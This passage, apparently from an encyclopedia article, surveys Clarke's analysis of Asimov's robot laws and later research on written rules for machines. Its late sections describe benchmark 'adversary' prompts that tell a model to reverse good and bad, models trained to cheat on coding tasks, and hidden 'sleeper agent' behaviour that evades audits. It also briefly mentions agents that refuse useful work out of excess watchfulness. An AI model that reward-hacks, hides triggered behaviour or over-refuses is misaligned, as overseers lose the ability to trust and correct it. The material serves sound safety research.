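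Some of the reasons for failure also apply to other rule sets. Any rule meant to cover situations nobody has listed must use general words, and the machine must apply them with incomplete information. It is therefore fair to conclude that failure is "probably inherent" in rules as ambitious as Asimov's, but the claim that success is "not possible" with any set of rules would need a different kind of argument.

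*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) argues from computability theory, the mathematics of what programs can and cannot work out. A typical argument of this kind supposes there is a checker that can tell, for any program, whether running it would harm people. For any program P, someone could then write a new program that simulates P harmlessly and hurts somebody if P ever finishes. The checker's verdict on the new program would reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can settle that question for every program, so the checker cannot exist. No collection of stories could establish such a general result. Engineers can still limit themselves to programs simple enough to check, and reject any they cannot clear.

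*Superintelligence cannot be contained* also lists three assumptions behind Asimov's laws: that programmers are willing to build them in, that they are able to, and that machines cannot get beyond them. If all three held, controlling AI would only require finding suitable principles and programming them in. Asimov grants these assumptions in most of his stories, and his robots still go wrong, which suggests that finding suitable principles is hard even when the assumptions hold.

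Clarke's article supports the claim that rules alone cannot guarantee safe behaviour, but nothing in it shows that rules are useless. A rule that prevents nine accidents in ten is worth keeping even though it is no guarantee. Asimov's stories contain evidence that the laws help. In "Runaround" the First Law finally brings Speedy out of his circle, and in "Little Lost Robot" the danger begins when officials delete part of a law. Clarke's own proposals include guidelines, professional codes and statutes, which would make no sense if he thought that rules achieved nothing.

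Rules may also work better when people, rather than robots, have to follow them. Hedlund and Persson (2024), in *Who Should Obey Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, doubt that general rules are a good way to make robots safe, because robots do not understand what they are doing or why. They therefore reword each law as a responsibility of AI developers and apply the result to an algorithm that recommends content online. The reworded laws have the same problems as the originals. Showing everyone the same results might protect democracy, which they count as a benefit to humanity, but it could harm individuals who need results suited to them. The Second Law does not specify whether the algorithm should obey its developer or its users, some of whom may be hackers, so Hedlund and Persson limit obedience to "authorised humans". Their example is hypothetical, so it is not evidence that developers would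 comply, but it shows that people can find and repair a fault in a rule, which a robot with fixed laws cannot safely do.

### Advice to designers and lawmakers

In the rest of Part 2, Clarke uses the laws as guidelines for the people who build, run and regulate machines, though much of his advice would be sound without reference to Asimov.

Clarke first considered whose interests count. Asimov's laws give nobody special treatment, not even a robot's owner, whereas organisations usually design computer systems for their own benefit. Companies had begun to involve users, but Clarke thought they did so because it improved the return on their investment. He wanted designers to recognise everyone affected by a system as a stakeholder, and he expected legislatures eventually to enforce standards for this. He pointed to consumer representatives who were helping to specify electronic payment systems,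 and to unions that negotiated over new technology. For large projects, governments might require public discussion of an independent social impact statement before anyone made a commitment. However, designers should adopt the laws' principle of equal protection without giving everyone equal authority over a machine, since an intruder could then switch off a robot security guard.

Clarke also tells designers to treat people as part of the system. Many programmers still thought of a computer as a closed box, even though its results depended on somebody reading a dial correctly or making a sensible decision from what was on the screen. Designers of cash machines also had to consider the safety of people using them at night. The poisoned milk illustrates the need to look at the whole system, because an engineer who tested each robot separately would find nothing wrong. Clarke adds that people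 readily attribute human qualities to computers, so a system should not present its output with more authority than it deserves, and should require users to keep using their own expertise.

Clarke considers most structured decisions suitable for machines if the cost is reasonable. These are decisions that a known procedure can settle from well-defined data. He would leave unstructured decisions to humans, and use computers to gather data and compare options in the cases between. *The Naked Sun* shows why humans are needed: its household robots clear away important evidence from a murder scene because nobody thought to order them to preserve it. Research turns some unstructured decisions into structured ones, but the reverse can also happen. For example, a family of viruses might mutate so fast that a previously reliable diagnostic program became dangerous.

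One of Clarke's reasons for this division is that trained people may make fewer serious mistakes than machines when a task needs common sense. That reason has weakened since 1994, because neural networks, which learn from examples, now handle many tasks for which nobody has written down a procedure. Clarke (2014), in *What Drones Inherit from Their Ancestors*, gives a reason that depends less on competence. When a neural network makes a decision, the nearest thing to an explanation is a statement of how much weight the software gave to each factor, so people who delegate a decision to it give up knowing the grounds for that decision. In the 1994 article, he also suggested that people would rather suffer from the mistakes of "an understandably incompetent human" than from those of a mysterious machine. He admits that this preference is not rational, but designers still have to take it into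 account.

Clarke recommends two layers of controls to manage risk. The first should ensure that any built-in laws are working at all times and that staff follow the design guidelines, and the second should audit the first. In a chemical plant, an automatic cut-off valve would be a first-layer control, and a regular test that the valve still closes would be a second-layer one. The meta-law is meant to put both layers inside the robot. An outside inspection is more credible because a fault in the robot cannot disable the inspector.

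Clarke wanted lawmakers to decide in advance who is liable when a robot causes harm, because people who know they will have to pay have a reason to take care. Courts could still set the amount. Liability is simple in Asimov's stories because the manufacturer keeps ownership of nearly every robot. In most real jurisdictions, Clarke found uncertainty, gaps in protection, high costs and long delays. If the milk had been poisoned by accident, the victim's family might have had to sue the makers of two robots, a software supplier and the householder, each of whom could blame the others. Clarke left each jurisdiction to decide who should bear the risk, based on its own approach to product liability.

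Finally, Clarke asked professional bodies such as the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for Computing Machinery to re-examine their codes of ethics. These codes mostly record standards members already hold, so they tend to lag behind the technology. He thought they gave too little weight to what computer-controlled machines could do and to how poorly existing laws and institutions handled the risks. A revised code would still be weak if nobody enforced it, and Clarke made this complaint in 2019 about the AI principles that companies and governments had begun to publish.

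## Later influence and tests of written rules for machines

Most later readers of Clarke's article came from machine ethics, the study of how to make machines follow ethical principles in their own decisions. Wendell Wallach and Peter Asaro made its two parts the first two of 35 chapters in their collection *Machine ethics and robot ethics*, under the heading "Laying foundations". An earlier collection, *Machine Ethics* (Cambridge University Press, 2011), has a chapter called "Asimov's Laws of Robotics", apparently a reprint of the same article. By April 2026 the database Scopus listed 78 citations of Part 2, or between two and three a year. That is a modest number, and scholarly citations don't show whether the article changed how anyone built machines.

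### Other objections and other laws

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson rejected Asimov's laws on moral grounds in *Asimov's "three laws of robotics" and machine metaethics* (2007) and *The Unacceptability of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics* (2011). Both works discuss Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man" (1976) and its robot hero, Andrew. Anderson argues that the laws wrongly require a robot with Andrew's characteristics to be a slave, and that Asimov himself rejected the laws in this story. She adds that a machine like Andrew could well be more ethical than most people.

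This argument assumes that Andrew has moral standing. For robots that lack it, Anderson borrows an argument from Immanuel Kant, who held that people have no direct duties to animals but should still treat them well, because cruelty to animals makes people crueller to one another. Cruelty to robots could have the same effect. The Three Laws place no duties on humans, so people could easily take them as permission to treat robots however they like.

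Clarke used the same story differently. Andrew becomes human by bringing about his own death, and Clarke mentions this only to ask whether a law requiring a robot to protect its own existence also rules out suicide. He remarks that the Second Law makes robots slaves, but he doesn't object to this and complains instead that the laws would not work reliably. Anderson's objection would be stronger if the laws did work reliably, because a robot that could never disobey would be more completely a slave. Anderson's 2007 article does not list Clarke among its references, so the two seem to have reached their objections separately.

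Anderson recommends starting with programs that advise people on ethical questions, because then nobody has to settle the machine's moral status. An early example, MedEthEx, advised health care workers on a single kind of dilemma. Clarke, too, wanted computers to compare options while people made the harder decisions.

In their 2009 article, Robin Murphy and David Woods cite both parts of Clarke's article as rare discussions of whether robots could perceive and reason well enough to follow the laws. On CRASAR's website, Murphy recalls a researcher who told the press that a robot met the First Law because it avoided people. The robot was only avoiding heat sources, so it would presumably have avoided other warm objects too.

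Murphy and Woods proposed three replacement laws. The first forbids people to deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. They complained that some research teams preferred to ask for forgiveness rather than permission. In 1995 a team from Carnegie Mellon University set out to drive a car autonomously from Pittsburgh to Los Angeles without all the necessary permits, and authorities stopped it in Kansas.

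Murphy and Woods's second law requires a robot to respond to people "as appropriate for their roles". It could ignore a hacker, or ask someone who exceeded their authority to get a superior's confirmation. An intruder could then no longer disable Clarke's security guard by telling it to wait, as long as the robot could recognize the intruder as one. The third law gives a robot enough independence to protect itself, provided it can hand over control smoothly. For example, a robot that loses its radio signal should be able to stop or return home. Murphy and Woods were dismayed that designers did not yet treat this as a standard feature.

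Words like "appropriate" and "highest standards" are no more precise than "harm". But designers and operators do most of the interpreting, and they can argue about a doubtful case before the robot goes into service.

In 2011, two British research councils, one for engineering and one for the arts and humanities, set out five principles for designers, builders and users of robots. One is that humans, not robots, are responsible agents. Another is that people should always be able to find out who is legally responsible for a robot. These two principles resemble advice Clarke gave in 1994, but the councils could easily have reached them without him, because product liability law already holds owners and manufacturers responsible for what a machine does.

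Clarke later wrote about regulating drones. *Understanding the Drone Epidemic* (2013) is the first of four papers in a series. In the second, he calls a drone "a flying computer" that depends on data links to its sensors and to the parts that act on its surroundings, which is close to his 1993 definition of a robot. He also proposed rules for drones in *Appropriate regulatory responses to the drone epidemic*. This work continues his interest in controlling machines that act on the world, but it is not evidence that lawmakers used the Asimov article.

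### Harm as a constraint on plans

Clarke had said that a real set of laws would need a much more formal approach. Weld and Etzioni tried such an approach in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (1994), published the same year as Part 2. They worked with a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions to achieve a goal. In one of their examples, a software agent ordered to bring disk use below 90% succeeds, but only by deleting irreplaceable files without backing them up.

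In Weld and Etzioni's scheme, which does not attempt a general definition of harm, a person lists the conditions that matter and attaches one of two constraints to each. Under *dont-disturb*, a condition that holds at the start of a plan must still hold after every action. This constraint overrides the user's orders, as the First Law does. Under *restore*, the agent may break a condition along the way, as long as the condition holds again by the end of the plan. For example, an agent might decompress some files to search them and compress them again afterwards. The user's orders override this constraint, so if the only way to carry out an order leaves a file uncompressed, the agent leaves it that way.

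For the disk problem, the *dont-disturb* condition is that each file is either on a backup tape or still on the disk. Before the planner adds an action to its plan, it checks every effect of the action against every constraint. Deleting a file that isn't on tape would break this one. The planner then has four possible responses:

- Go ahead, if the effect was already true at the start.
- Prevent the circumstances in which the action does damage, if it does damage only in some.
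- Add a step that keeps the condition true, such as copying the file to tape.
- Drop the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

The first two don't apply here, so the planner has to back the file up or leave it alone. If it can't find a safe plan, the agent should refuse the order.

Constraints of the *dont-disturb* kind can never contradict one another, because they forbid only new damage and an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. They have this advantage over Asimov's laws because they omit the half of the First Law that requires a robot to prevent harm. An agent with that duty may break a rule by doing nothing, and when two people are in danger at the same time, it can again be unable to meet its duty to both.

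Weld and Etzioni considered adding that duty and saw several problems. An agent that doesn't know what its user is trying to do might tidy up while the user is still working. They also expected people to find a watchful agent "extremely annoying". In a complex world, the agent might refuse useful work and spend all its time checking for dangers.

Weld and Etzioni also assume that their planner has complete and correct information about the starting state, that nothing changes unless it acts, and that every action has exactly the effects it predicts. Nobody could use such an agent for the milk murder in *The Naked Sun*, because its information would include the poison. Trade-offs also remain largely unsolved. Weld and Etzioni note that an omelette requires broken eggs, but neither of their constraints determines how many. They present these problems as open questions, without citing Clarke.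 Their scheme makes precise prohibitions workable in a small, predictable world, but most of Clarke's difficulties arise outside such a world.

Etzioni later proposed broader rules for AI. The first, as given in Robohub's *Isaac Asimov's 3 laws of AI updated*, subjects an AI system to all the laws that apply to its human operator. With this rule, no one has to write a new definition of harm, but the machine, or the people responsible for it, must still work out what the law requires.

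### Constitutions in plain English

In 2009, roboticists still objected that they could not build Asimov's laws into robots because the laws were in English, asking "how the heck do you program that?" Language models have removed this obstacle, because a developer can now put a constitution, a written list of principles, into a model's instructions. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) used Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark to test how well this works.

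For some of the benchmark's questions, the researchers took real images of homes and offices and had an image generator add a hazard, such as a chainsaw on a table. They based others on injury reports from US hospitals, and the rest are ethical dilemmas. The model being tested receives a constitution, a scene and a proposed instruction, and decides whether the instruction violates the constitution. The researchers compare its answer with human judgments of whether the instruction is desirable. The full data set has almost three million instructions, but only 1,140 human labels.

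An "adversary" version also adds a prompt that tells the model to treat good as bad and bad as good while still strictly following its constitution. This helps separate the guidance in the written rules from the model's own values. The scores below show the percentage of verdicts by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that agreed with the human judgments.

| Constitution | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
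| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws after ten rounds of amendment | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Best constitution (128 rules) | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

In the normal version, the Three Laws scored only 1.5 points higher than no constitution. Even this comparison favours the laws, because a model without a constitution had to answer the vaguer question of whether an instruction was desirable. "Do no harm" scored 86.3%, more than the Three Laws. Three words give little guidance, so the model probably already had most of the judgment it needed. The adversary version shows more about the rules themselves, and the longer constitutions generally did better in it.

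Language models produced the best constitution, starting from rules they had derived from the images. They merged the rules into a list, then repeatedly looked for problems with each rule and amended it. After ten rounds, the list had grown to about 298,000 characters, some 800 times the length of the Three Laws. This length fits Clarke's prediction that realistic rules would be far more complex than Asimov's, but it also makes the rules hard for people to check before a robot uses them. A list of 32 rules with about 12,500 characters did nearly as well, at 82.3%.

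Ten rounds of amendment lowered the Three Laws' average score from 75.1% to 67.7%, with most of the loss in the adversary version. The amendments introduced the idea of minimising harm, a sensible exception for cases like the robot surgeon's. The score probably fell because a model has to use its own values to decide which harm is smaller, and the adversary prompt had reversed those values.

Ambiguous wording again caused problems. In a live demonstration over video, a model correctly objected to using a knife on a hand, but also objected to cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items.

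A constitution also cannot supply facts that a robot lacks. Sermanet and colleagues give the example of a robot ordered to deliver a "cake" that is really a bomb. They accept that no constitution would help if the robot has no trustworthy information except the order, which is much the same difficulty as in the poisoned milk example. They also propose a separate "safety brain" to check commands before the robot's body carries them out.

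In a test on seven driving situations, a checker with Asimov's laws, including the Zeroth Law, judged five correctly. A checker with no constitution judged all seven correctly when its prompt told it to reason in steps and treat the scene as real. Seven cases are weak evidence, but the result again suggests that a capable model with good instructions may not need Asimov's wording.

### Judging an answer and acting on it

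A second test, *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), drew on science fiction. A language model recalled important decisions by robots and AI systems in 824 works, mostly fiction, and wrote alternatives to each. Human raters then marked some of these decisions and alternatives as desirable or undesirable. The machines' original decisions matched the raters' judgments only 21.2% of the time. Gemini's answers matched them 79.4% of the time without a constitution, 91.0% with the original Three Laws, and 95.8% with the best constitution, an amended version of those laws.

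These figures come from a small sample. Three people labelled 264 answers to 51 questions, and the scores count only the 189 on which all three agreed, which were probably the easier ones. The scores for the original and amended laws differ by nine answers. As before, the model without a constitution had to answer a harder question. In the adversary version, the amended laws scored 45.0% and the originals 70.9%, so the amendment that helped a well-meaning model made the laws easier to subvert.

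Sermanet and colleagues infer from their results that the common plot device of machines misinterpreting their orders does not match modern AI. This goes too far, because the benchmark question already describes the situation and each possible response, and the model only has to judge which responses are acceptable. A robot at work has to notice the danger, think of a response, predict what it will do and carry it out, perhaps while pursuing a goal that conflicts with the rule. The small robot that had to keep two simulated humans out of a hole had a suitable rule, but it often saved neither of them.

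Kolář (2026), in *Emergent Alignment*, used the Three Laws to train a model. A model trained to cheat on programming tasks may also start to give unethical answers on other subjects, and Kolář added a "conscience" step to prevent this. A frozen copy of the model checks each answer against the Three Laws and marks it as ethical, neutral or non-ethical. Training then uses pairs of bad and better answers to steer the model away from the bad ones. This part of the training has a weight of 0.1, compared with 1 for the main task.

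A larger model graded the answers to 24 harmless questions. The model with the Three Laws conscience step scored 91, while one without any such protection scored 85. But both became equally good at the cheating task, so the step limited the wider damage without stopping the behaviour that the training rewarded.

Kolář also tried replacing the Three Laws with a version that included the Zeroth Law, the question "what would Jesus do?", and the legal standard of a reasonable person, but the choice made a negligible difference. This is further evidence that such rules work mainly by invoking values the model has already learned. The method also failed to detect a "sleeper agent", a model with hidden bad behaviour, until something triggered that behaviour. An audit that only asked questions would have the same problem as the interviewers of the altered robot in "Little Lost Robot".
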